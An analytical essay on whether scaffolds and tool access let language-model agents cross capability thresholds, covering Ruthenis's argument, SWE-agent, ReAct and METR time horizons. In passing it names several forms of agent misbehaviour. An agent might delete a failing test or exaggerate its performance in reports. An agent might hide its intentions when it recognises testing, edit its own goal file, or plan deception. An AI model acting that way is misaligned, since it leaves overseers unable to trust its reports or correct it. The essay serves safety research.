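# Scaffolding and tool access as a way past model-level capability thresholds

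## The threshold argument and the parts of an AI agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it answers one prompt and stops. Developers turn a model into an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, by surrounding it with ordinary software that feeds it information, carries out the actions it proposes and stores the results. This software is called the scaffold, or the "harness" in many papers from 2026.

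One argument about AI risk holds that dangerous behaviour begins only once a system understands its own situation and can pursue a goal over a long stretch of work. On this view, systems below that threshold behave well because they are incapable of behaving dangerously, so their good record is weak evidence about later systems. The difference between the model and the agent matters here because a system might cross the threshold without a larger or better-trained model. A better scaffold around an existing model might be enough, and anyone who can program can write a scaffold.

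### What a model does in one call

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which developers adjust during training and then leave fixed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a program queries a model. The program translates the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that index the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens incrementally, and the program translates them back into text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a single query can use.

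A call does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps no record of it. A chatbot appears to remember earlier remarks because the software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Anthropic instructs programmers to do this in *Using the Messages API*, its guide to working with the Claude models. Programmers can also write Claude's earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from text it did not produce. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's service store the conversation until five minutes after the last request, but this record is also outside the model.

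A bare model cannot act, either. It can write a command to delete a file, but another program has to run it.

### What the scaffold adds

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, uses "scaffolding" to mean code that surrounds a language model and extends its abilities. The term does not usually cover changes to the model's internals, such as those made by further training.

The control loop is the central part of an agent. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the loop begins by assembling a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as running a shell command. After a tool call, Codex executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Bolin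 points out that one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

Tools are the actions that the loop can carry out for the model. Codex has a shell, a planning tool and web search, and users can connect others. Its opening prompt also describes the agent's working folder, which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission. Training could not have put these facts into the weights because they differ between users' machines.

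The prompt grows with every step while the context window stays the same size. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents that history. A scaffold can also use external memory, saving notes or records outside the weights and putting them back into the context window later, perhaps in another session.

Orchestration means dividing work among several model calls or agents and combining their results. *AgenticRepair* (2026), for example, uses several agents to repair security flaws in programs. When its developers gave the same information to a single agent instead, performance fell by 44.5%. They think the agent struggled to process so much material at once.

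In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. They divide H into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, the control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. Discussions of risk can easily overlook the governance layer, through which a scaffold can restrain an agent as well as extend it, since software that runs a model's commands can also refuse them or hold them until a person approves. Guo and colleagues also report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights. Because the models of 2025 and 2026 learn to work inside scaffolds, the term "bare model" is partly an idealisation for them.

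### One kind of task, with and without a scaffold

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for software repair, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python packages. For example, a user might report that a function crashes on certain inputs, and the task is to find the fault and fix it. A repair counts only if the relevant tests pass afterwards.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using GPT-4 Turbo, a leading OpenAI model of the time, to fix reported software faults. In the first, a search program put the files most relevant to the report in the prompt, and the model wrote its whole repair in one go. It could not open other files or check whether its repair ran, and it fixed 1.31% of the faults. The same model fixed 12.47% inside the SWE-agent scaffold, where it could search the package, view a file 100 lines at a time, replace particular lines and run the tests. If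 an edit broke the syntax, the scaffold discarded it and returned the error. The scaffold also shortened all but the last five results to one line each to save space in the context window.

A smaller set of 300 tasks separates the effect of the loop from the effect of the tools. The single call solved 2.67% of them, a loop with only an ordinary command line solved 11%, and the full scaffold solved 18%. So the plain loop accounted for a little over half of the gain and careful tool design for the rest. But a search tool that showed matches one by one lowered the success rate to 12%, from 15.7% with no special search tool, because the model tended to page through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window.

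The single-call arrangement was not quite a bare model, since a program had already chosen the files. The scaffold also cost far more, at $1.59 per solved task against $0.13, and GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents with and without the ability to run code, leaving the rest of the scaffold in place. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fixed 64% of the faults with it and 63% without. Most of the commercial agents' repairs took only one edit, and when those agents failed, their own checks had usually passed. The result shows that a part that seems essential can add almost nothing, but it concerns only one tool and leaves open what the loop as a whole contributes.

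### Ruthenis's argument

Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) states the threshold argument clearly and rather uncompromisingly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Alignment means making an AI's aims match those its makers intend.) Ruthenis was responding to people who had studied how language models work and concluded that the older fears about AI did not apply to those models.

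Ruthenis starts with people, who steer the world towards their goals and do it better the more intelligent they are. They can plot and deceive. Their values are complicated and sometimes drift in strange directions, and groups whose values differ only slightly have often fought bitterly. The original worry about AI was that a machine might share these traits and be more intelligent than any person. Ruthenis thinks the danger comes from how such a system plans. It models the world, works out where each possible action would lead, searches for the actions that best serve its own goals, and hides all this from anyone who might interfere.

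Ruthenis then accepts most of what his opponents say about language models. They argue that a model's responses are closer to trained reflexes than to plans. Training moves the weights towards whatever the trainers reward, so if a model had machinery for working out what people want in order to fool them, training would replace it with machinery that simply does what they want. Ruthenis agrees, and expects that developers could scale such models up a thousandfold under the same kind of training without producing an agent that plots.

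He draws a different lesson from it, though. He argues that if language models cannot plan in this hidden way, they are not the kind of system the worry was about, so their behaviour neither strengthens nor weakens it. He compares this to studying gorilla brains, which would not help anyone much to win a moral philosophy debate against a human.

Ruthenis does not use Bayes's rule, but it helps clarify the argument. Let G be the good behaviour of today's models and D the proposition that systems past the threshold will be dangerous. Observing G should change the estimate of D only if P(G | D) differs from P(G | not D). If today's models cannot scheme, they will behave well whether or not D is true, so the two probabilities are about equal and G is almost no evidence about D. But this equality depends on a sharp threshold. If habits that training instils below the threshold persist above it,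 or if weaker systems scheme a little and clumsily, then G is some evidence about D.

One commenter on Ruthenis's post made a similar point. The commenter agreed that the good conduct of ordinary chatbots is not much evidence about more powerful systems, but thought "nearly no data" was an overstatement, because researchers can learn a significant amount from deliberate experiments on today's models. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been accurate, but kept his core claim that nobody has shown that what happens inside current models captures everything that would happen inside an AGI. This weaker argument is hard to fault, but it no longer supports ignoring the evidence from current systems.

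Ruthenis holds that the limit on how dangerous language models can be is also the limit on how useful they can be, because a system that cannot pursue its own plans will not found new fields of science either. AI companies want to remove the limit on usefulness, and if they succeed, they also remove the guarantee of safety. Ruthenis imagines a developer who correctly concludes that language models are safe, later improves the design, and still thinks of the result as "just an LLM with some scaffolding and a tiny tweak", so nobody notices that the old conclusion no longer applies.

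Scaffolding gets only that passing mention, and Ruthenis mainly had in mind a change to the model's architecture. His commenters argued that agency could come from what surrounds the model. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he wrote that increasingly contrived scaffolds had yielded almost no improvement, and that if language models had any seed of real autonomy, a crude control loop from early 2023 such as AutoGPT would have brought it out. The claim about improvement looks wrong given a ninefold gain on SWE-bench. Ruthenis's reply is that benchmarks reward solutions close to the training data, while real agency means staying on target when a task has grown far from anything familiar. The disagreement is therefore about whether success on bounded repairs shows a small degree of the dangerous property or a different ability entirely.

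### Abilities, dispositions and two kinds of threshold

Ruthenis's hidden planner needs two abilities that are easier to examine separately. Situational awareness is knowing what one is, where one is running and who is watching, and being able to act on that knowledge. Long-horizon agency is pursuing a goal through many dependent steps and recovering from errors. The planner needs the first to know that there is anyone to deceive and the second to carry a deception to completion. An agent that edits a file, sees a test fail and revises the edit shows a little long-horizon agency. It would show situational awareness if it could tell a practice repository from a company's live system and adjusted its behavior accordingly.

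The usual measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person would need. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, however long the agent itself takes. The time horizon applies to a model and its scaffold together. It does not measure what the agent would do with its abilities if nobody had set it a task.

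That last matter concerns disposition, meaning what a system tends to do in given circumstances, as distinct from what it can do. A repair agent with a shell can delete the test that exposes a fault, making the fault seem to vanish. Whether it tends to do so is a separate fact, which can change with the circumstances.

The term "capability threshold" has two meanings. In Ruthenis's argument, it is the level of ability at which dangerous dispositions begin. Nobody knows where this level lies, and it may not be a single point. In AI companies' safety policies and some laws, it is the level of ability that triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards. Companies and lawmakers set these thresholds, usually defining each by a harmful thing the model could help a person do, and can revise them.

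A system can cross either threshold without crossing the other. A model that gives expert help with a cyberattack to anyone who asks may need strict safeguards even if it has no aims of its own. An agent could also begin to conceal its behaviour while still scoring below the limit on every listed danger.

Scaffolds bear fairly directly on the written thresholds because testers have to decide what scaffolding to give a model before they measure it. AISafety.info recommends putting serious effort into this because users will build scaffolds to make a released model more powerful, and because prompts alone often fail to bring out what it can do. This work is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it already has. Testers have no such procedure for the threshold in Ruthenis's argument, since a system that had crossed it would have reason to hide that.

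## The argument that a scaffold can cross the threshold

Ruthenis expected the dangerous change to come from a new model architecture. Other writers on AI risk think it could come from the software around an existing model. Their arguments share a structure, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system is dangerous in the way Ruthenis describes only if it has situational awareness and long-horizon agency.
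2. Situational awareness and long-horizon agency belong to whole working systems, and not to a model's weights alone.
3. A scaffold can supply them to a model that lacks them on its own.
4. Therefore a change in how people deploy a model can take a system across the threshold, even if nobody trains a larger or better model.

The first premise gives necessary conditions for a system to be dangerous, but they may not be sufficient. An agent could know exactly where it is running and work for weeks towards a goal, yet have no tendency to deceive or harm anyone. The conclusion is therefore only that a scaffold supplying both abilities removes the incapacity that kept the system harmless. What the system does next depends on its disposition. Losing that incapacity would still matter a great deal to Ruthenis, because on his account it is what makes current models safe.

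### What a scaffold could supply

The second premise depends on what "agency" means. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define it as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A bare model lacks this capacity because it only produces text.

More training would not remove every limit of this kind. No model, however large, can contain a password that a colleague chose this morning, but an agent that can search files or send a message might find it. The same is true of part of situational awareness. Training can teach a model that it is a language model and that companies test such models, but not which computer it will be running on after training.

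The premise is less convincing for planning. A prisoner with no phone or visitors can do very little to the outside world but can still plan an escape, and a definition of agency that left out planning would miss what worries the guards. Ruthenis was concerned with plans that form inside the network, and the ability to form them could exist in the weights before anyone connects the model to anything.

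A thought experiment supports the third premise. It involves an oracle, a program that answers every question correctly but has no aims of its own. With a few lines of code, a programmer can list the actions available through a computer, ask the oracle which would best serve some goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. Together, the oracle and the code pursue the goal for as long as the programmer leaves them running.

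But the oracle in this thought experiment already does most of the planning, because choosing the best action from a list means predicting where each one leads. The loop adds a goal, access to the world and repetition. If the oracle chose badly, the loop would carry out one bad choice after another. So the thought experiment shows that a scaffold can make an agent out of something that plans well when asked, but leaves open whether it can do the same with something that plans badly. The phrase "a model that lacks them" covers both cases.

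### Three claims of different strength

People who say scaffolds matter for safety may be making any of three claims. Let C(M, H) be the ability of an agent made of model M and scaffold H, C(M, ∅) the ability of the bare model, and T the threshold.

- Scaffolds add some capability: C(M, H) > C(M, ∅). The SWE-agent result on software repair is enough to establish this for at least one kind of task.
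- Scaffolds bring a threshold forward: C(M, ∅) < T ≤ C(M, H), for a model already close to T. A later model would have reached T with little help, so the scaffold changes the date.
- Scaffolds make a weak model dangerous: C(M, H) ≥ T even though C(M, ∅) is far below T. Old models whose weights anyone can download would then become dangerous as soon as somebody wrote the right software, and limits on training new models would not prevent it.

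The notation simplifies in two ways. It represents ability as a single number, but a scaffold that helps a model repair software may do nothing for its ability to deceive. It also leaves out the resources a scaffold uses, and one that needs a billion calls to complete a task crosses the threshold only in theory.

### The exchange under Ruthenis's post

The comments on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* contain two versions of the scaffold argument. One commenter, apparently the AI researcher Alex Turner, put the chance of a huge catastrophe on the current course at 5–15%. He thought that AI systems would remain tools until somebody turned them into agents, and expected the agency of dangerous systems to come from "scaffolding-like structures". He did not expect the catastrophe to come from a model that secretly deceives people within its internal computations.

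Turner insisted on this for a practical reason. If deception takes place inside the network and never appears in what the model writes, researchers need ways to inspect the network. If the danger is a model that someone has put in a scaffold and told to behave badly, they need to watch the scaffold and the people who run it. Ruthenis asked what evidence supported Turner's expectation. He thought the two sides had about equally little, since one was generalising from humans and the other from language models, and either comparison might not hold.

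Another commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, suggested that an agent could be quite powerful even if it could do little consequentialist reasoning (choosing actions by working out their results) within a single forward pass, the computation a model runs to produce each token. The agent would do that reasoning in written language, over many passes. Greenblatt gave a probability of around 15% that AI would be able to automate research and development while its forward passes were still this weak.

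A reply to Greenblatt argued that the figure should be much higher, and cited theoretical work. Designs that train efficiently tend to be limited in what they can compute in one pass. A transformer, the usual design for language models, can compute more when it writes out intermediate steps. Even a simple linear predictor of the next token can in principle compute anything a computer can, if its training examples include sufficiently detailed steps. These results show that a capable system can be built from weak components, but not that anyone could find the necessary training examples or that the process would finish in a reasonable time.

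Written reasoning is a clear example of a process that can do things none of its individual steps can. It is not itself a scaffold, since a bare model can produce a long chain of reasoning in one call. A control loop extends this process beyond one call and lets the model use the results of actions in its reasoning.

Ruthenis objected that a system able to automate all research but unable to reason about consequences made no sense to him. Greenblatt basically agreed, explaining that only the single pass would lack this ability, while the agent as a whole would have it. In his original comment, Ruthenis had also called it conceivable that models set up to reason in writing could be transformative in some way without "taking off", meaning without runaway growth in ability. He noted that, as his post had mentioned, models with a scaffold and a slight tweak may not be "mere LLMs", so the limits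 on language models' abilities and potential harm may not apply to them.

This concedes much of the scaffold argument. It limits the claim that language models are safe to models without clever scaffolds, and companies now routinely put their models in scaffolds. When another commenter asked what would happen once people spent billions of dollars on scaffolding, Ruthenis predicted that the standard arrangement would not produce a planner and that anything complex enough to do so would not count as just a language model. That distinction does not help a regulator determine whether a product is safe.

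Ruthenis also expected the route to fail in practice, because turning a language model into a general agent through written reasoning would need a prohibitive amount of computation, and better architectures would arrive first. He called this a hunch, based on the repeated failures of AutoGPT and on private ideas he did not want to publish, and said he would not be totally astonished if some clever method worked. The modest cost of SWE-agent's repairs is weak evidence against him, since those repairs were short and his hunch was about general agents.

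In a separate exchange, Ruthenis accepted that sufficiently clever scaffolding could probably supply slow, deliberate thought. But he considered finding that scaffold a hard scientific problem, and expected developers to reach AGI by tinkering with architectures before they solved it. The other commenter replied that people were already getting quite good results over short chains of steps, and that the main obstacle was that models were too inconsistent to keep going for long. If that is right, progress depends more on the model than on a theory of scaffolds.

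### Why agents improved more slowly than Herd expected

Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of language-model agents, was among the earliest and most alarmed to argue that scaffolds are powerful. His *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) responded to AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs that put GPT-4 in a loop. The loop divided a goal into subtasks, worked on them, called other software when necessary, and used the model to choose the next subtask and judge whether the last one was good enough. Herd compared these additions to human executive function, reflection and memory for events, and thought they would very probably make the underlying model much more effective.

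Herd was also struck by how easy these agents were to build. BabyAGI had taken about three days, with GPT-4 writing the code, so he expected improvements to come easily too, and the internet to be full of such agents within a year. Somebody had already made ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. Herd thought it was too stupid to get far, but pointed out that it would improve with better models and with better programs wrapped around them.

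Herd returned to the subject after OpenAI and others had released models trained specially to reason, and reported that progress had been slower than he expected. Step-by-step reasoning had worked less well than he had hoped because people seldom write down all the steps of their thinking, so the training text contained too few examples. Agents had also struggled to read web pages, whose underlying code is often messy, until developers gave them models that could view the page as an image. There had also been more enthusiasm for making better models than better agents.

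Herd still expected scaffolded models to be the first dangerous AGIs, but his explanation favours the modest versions of the claim. Scaffolds needed a better model to handle reasoning and web pages. Programmers had spent time working around the web-page problem by hand, but a model with vision solved it. This is what one would expect if scaffolds help models that are nearly capable enough cross thresholds sooner, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a good scaffold makes a weak model dangerous.

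A more worrying explanation is that agents were weak because few people had worked on them. If so, existing models might be capable of much more than anyone had seen. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called this "dry tinder" in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), where he explained why Evals, the testing group that became METR, should eventually publish more of what it learned about model capabilities. He argued that if language-model agents are weak because of exceptionally low investment, investment will increase once the incentives grow, and developers will then quickly make all the easy improvements.

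The unused capability is the difference C(M, H\*) − C(M, H), where H is the best scaffold anyone has built and H\* is the best anyone could build at a reasonable cost. Developers can close this gap quickly because they do not have to train a new model. On this view, holding back work on agents does not remove the danger and makes it arrive more suddenly. Christiano judged that speeding up this work was neutral or perhaps good, partly because he thinks such agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI.

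A commenter on Christiano's post doubted the condition his argument depends on. The commenter knew of no reasonably natural task on which splitting a problem among subprocesses, as AutoGPT does, worked better than a well-written prompt. Someone replied with the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that the parts mattered. The commenter accepted the example but suspected that people build elaborate scaffolds mainly because they cannot train the model themselves, and that a company such as OpenAI would train the model on the task and need only a simple scaffold.

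According to the reply, training could produce a better agent, but somebody would usually assemble a passable one from an existing model first, because training is expensive and extra calls are comparatively cheap. This is a good argument that scaffolds allow thresholds to be reached earlier. The reply also predicts that the gap would mostly close at some level of capability, and that scaffolds probably wouldn't help much with insights that draw on a lot of unfamiliar information, since such work is hard to divide into smaller tasks.

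Researchers can test the disagreement between Christiano and the sceptic by building better scaffolds for old models without changing their weights. If low investment was the obstacle, the old models should improve greatly. They should stay weak if the obstacle was training, and most of the gains should come with new models. Two of Herd's three reasons point to training, as does the observation by Guo and colleagues that developers increasingly train planning and tool use into the weights.

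### How scaffolds spread

Stephen Fowler, another writer on AI safety, pointed out in 2023 that training a leading model takes a large company, whereas anyone who knows English can adjust a prompt and soon see whether the agent works better. Developers publish their scaffolds, and others copy and change the ones they like, in a process that resembles natural selection. Fowler expected programmers to favour agents that act successfully without supervision, especially if they make money. He also suggested that an agent that exaggerated its performance in its reports might be copied more often, whether or not anyone intended this.

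Fowler also thought that the tidy structure of scaffolds makes it easier for an agent to alter itself. To change its own behaviour, a network would have to work out which of its billions of weights to adjust, whereas an agent whose goals and instructions are in a text file could edit the file if it had permission. A commenter pointed out that programmers can easily refuse that permission, but added that this helps only if they do so.

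These concerns make the argument's conclusion more troubling if it is true. A system could cross the threshold without any company deciding to build a more powerful one, and the necessary software could then spread as quickly as people could download it. But the concerns are not evidence that the conclusion is true, and Fowler only assumed for the sake of discussion that scaffolded models could lead to AGI. When a reader questioned this, he gave a 5–25% chance that better scaffolding would produce general intelligence, or at least a system that could improve itself until it got there. Another reader was more than 50% confident that GPT-4 in a proper scaffold would be roughly human-level AGI. The following year, GPT-4 Turbo in the SWE-agent scaffold still failed to repair most of the software faults it was given.

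### What the argument does to evidence about safety

If scaffolds can supply the dangerous abilities, tests of bare models may miss the danger. Good behaviour in single calls might also not carry over to the agent, even when the model writes every word of the agent's reasoning. A commenter on Ruthenis's post thought it mostly would, so aligning an agent made of language models would largely reduce to aligning the models. Ruthenis replied with the example of a model trained never to talk about murder. An agent with general intelligence built from that model would still have to consider deaths when it plans, if only to avoid causing them, so it would invent a substitute word or find another way around the restriction. The example assumes a very capable agent, and a less capable one might simply plan badly, but it shows that an agent can lack a safety property that its underlying models have.

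The same reasoning makes it harder to dismiss the evidence from current systems. One of Ruthenis's critics compared AI developers to engineers who might be building either car engines or soapbox racers. Work on engines would teach us a lot about how to make cars safe, while work on soapbox racers would teach us little, but then no small adjustment would turn the result into a racing car. Ruthenis's position seems to require that current models be too different from dangerous ones to learn from, yet close enough that a tweak could make them dangerous.

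The scaffold argument offers a way to reconcile the two claims, because the bare model may provide little evidence about later systems while the agent built on it provides a good deal. But if today's scaffolded models already have situational awareness and long-horizon agency, even in part, they can misbehave in the relevant way, and their good behaviour is evidence that later systems may be safe. Someone who holds that scaffolds have already crossed the threshold therefore cannot also say that current systems provide no data.

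A made-up example shows how strong this evidence might be. Let D again be the proposition that systems past the threshold will be dangerous, and suppose we initially think it 50% likely. Suppose a scaffolded agent would behave well throughout a set of tests with probability 0.95 if D is false, and with probability 0.7 if D is true, since it might realise that testers were watching and hide its intentions. Good behaviour then lowers the probability of D to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.95), or about 42%. Bad behaviour raises it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence against D, but it becomes weaker evidence the more reliably agents recognise tests, which brings us closer to Ruthenis's position for a different reason.

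### What evidence each premise needs

To test whether danger requires both awareness and agency, researchers would have to measure the dispositions of systems that differ in the two. Finding deception and sabotage only in systems with a good deal of both would support the premise. Clumsy scheming by systems with very little of either would count against it, and would also mean researchers could learn about the danger early.

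Researchers could test whether the abilities belong to whole systems by keeping the weights fixed and changing what surrounds the model. For example, they could ask the same model whether it is being tested, first with only the question and then with access to files, logs and notes from earlier sessions. If its accuracy hardly changed, its awareness of being tested would have been in the weights already.

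The claim that a scaffold can supply long-horizon agency needs more careful testing, because a developer who divides a task into steps in advance has done some of the planning for the agent. A fair experiment would use tasks the developer had not seen, preferably ones unlike the training data, to address Ruthenis's objection about benchmarks. It would also give the bare model an equal computing budget for repeated attempts, so that gains from extra computation were not mistaken for agency.

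The most useful test of this conclusion is to compare an old model in the best available scaffold with newer models in a simple one, on the same tasks. If the old model matched one released a few months later, scaffolds would be letting models reach the threshold a few months sooner. There would be good reason to think that a scaffold can make a weak model dangerous only if the old model kept up with models several generations ahead.

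## How a control loop turns single answers into long tasks

A model that answers one prompt at a time can still work through a hundred steps if a program keeps asking it for the next one. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described the simplest widely used loop of this kind. Its name joins "reason" and "act". In outline, the program is:

```
context = instructions + examples + task
repeat up to a step limit:
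    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is "finish": return the answer
    result = run(action)
    context = context + thought + action + result
```

The last line adds what the model finds out to the context. Without it, a finding at step 3 could not affect step 4. The thought is written reasoning that changes nothing outside the context. It might split the task into parts, note a useful fact or explain why the last search failed.

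Yao and colleagues tested the loop with PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and gave the model three actions: search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, and finish. On questions that needed facts from several articles, the model answered 27.4% correctly with the loop and 29.4% when it reasoned in a single answer without looking anything up. The model was better at checking factual claims with the loop, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%.

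The researchers also read a sample of the failures on the multi-article questions. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without the loop and none of those with it. But the loop introduced a new kind of failure, in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The researchers stopped each attempt after five or seven steps, depending on the task, because more steps did not help.

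Researchers dispute how much the written thoughts contribute. According to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), ReAct's success in a text game came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions. This weakens the claim that the loop improves planning, but a model still needs some loop to act on what it has just seen.

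### Adding parts to the loop

To add a written plan, the program asks the model to list the steps before the loop starts and keeps the list in the context. At step 50, the model can then read what comes next instead of working it out again. Claude Code and Codex both prompt their models to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

After each action, the program checks the work, for example by running a test or using a second model call to judge whether it is acceptable. If the work fails, the program gives the model the feedback and lets it try again. Guo and colleagues argue that this is the main advance over earlier methods, which chose what information to show the model but could not detect when it had strayed from the task.

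Summaries like those Codex makes deal with the growing context, but Anthropic found them insufficient for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to end its work early when it seemed to be near the limit of its context window. Anthropic's engineers therefore used resets, in which the program started a new agent with an empty window and a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. A reset removes the accumulated context, but the new agent has only the information in the file.

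Before each action in METR's Triframe scaffold, an adviser call suggests a strategy, several parallel calls each propose an action, and several more compare and rate the proposals. The program carries out only the highest-rated action. If each of three independent proposals has a 0.9 probability of being good, at least one will be good 99.9% of the time, but the raters still have to recognise it. In METR's preliminary measurements, OpenAI's GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct.

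### Why long tasks fail

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and the model completes each with probability p regardless of what happened before, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, it gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time. At p = 0.90, it does so about once in 38,000 attempts.

Now add a check that catches a share c of failed steps and allows one retry. A step succeeds if the first attempt works, or if the first attempt fails, the check catches the failure and the retry works. The new reliability of each step is

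p′ = p + (1 − p)cp.

With c = 0.9, the stronger model's reliability per step rises from 0.99 to 0.9989, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. The weaker model's reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.981, and it completes 100 steps about 15% of the time. That is a very large improvement, but the weaker model with the check still does worse than the stronger model without it. The table shows how the result depends on the quality of the check and the retry.

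| Arrangement, for 100 steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37% | 0.003% |
| Check catches 90%, one retry | 90% | 15% |
| Same check, but only half of retries succeed | 58% | 0.35% |
| Check catches 90%, unlimited retries | 90% | 33% |
| Perfect check, one retry | 99% | 37% |

Even with a perfect check and one retry, the weaker model only matches the unaided stronger one. Retrying helps the stronger model more because its second attempts are also more likely to succeed.

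The same formula gives the length of task a model can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the number of steps at which success falls to s as ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 50%, this is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task ten times longer. A scaffold can therefore matter a great deal for a model that is already reliable.

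### Errors that a check cannot repair

More retries do not help when the check misses the error. With unlimited retries, the weaker model in the table still succeeds only 33% of the time, because a tenth of its failed attempts pass the check. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude made a poor checker at first. It would identify a real fault, conclude that it was unimportant and approve the work. Agents also rated their own work too highly, and the engineers found it much easier to make a separate checking agent sceptical than to make the working agent self-critical. Even then, they had to revise the checker's instructions several times, and it still missed faults in less obvious parts of the program.

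A model that failed because it misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again on a retry, but the formula treats the two attempts as independent. If only half of retries work, the weaker model's chance of finishing falls from 15% to about 0.3%. An error message can help by giving the model new information, whereas "try again" may not.

A wrong plan is worse, because the agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail. If the plan is right with probability q, the chance of success is q·p′ⁿ, so checking individual steps can never raise it above q. METR saw Claude Opus 4.5 make a four-step plan in Claude Code, find only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submit it anyway. Anthropic's engineers told their planning agent to avoid technical details, because a mistake there would spread into everything built on it.

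Retries also require that the agent can undo the failed step or repeat it. One METR task allowed a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automatic script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them. Triframe's raters could in principle stop such an action before it happened, while a check afterwards would come after the queries were used up.

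### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of attempts would still have been free of errors.

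Part of the decline came from the growing context, and part from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers changed the models' earlier answers so that a set share were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. One explanation is that these models learned to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

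This is a serious problem for a loop like ReAct, because the program adds every mistake to the context. Removing the earlier history reduced the effect, which suggests that a scaffold can help by resetting the context. Telling the models to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Training solved the problem more completely. Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models answering without written reasoning managed no more than six, while GPT-5 managed 2,176. Adding numbers is far simpler than most real work, and the researchers call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Still, these results suggest that much of the ability to sustain a long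 task comes from the model.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR's data cover more realistic tasks. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers find an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work could explain the shape of these curves. The probability of success on a task of t minutes would be

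S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, and the time horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He thought the pattern was indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. Humans' success fell more slowly with task length, perhaps because they corrected more of their errors.

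Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls over time if κ is smaller. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. More capable models failed less often overall, but κ showed no clear trend with capability. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted that the failure rate probably declines, so agents do better on very long tasks than his first model implied and worse on short ones.

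However, the curve can bend this way even if the failure rate never changes within any task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 100 minutes. The agent then succeeds on an average of 56% of 20-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict 31% at 40 minutes, but the average is 41%, because most of the successes come from the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

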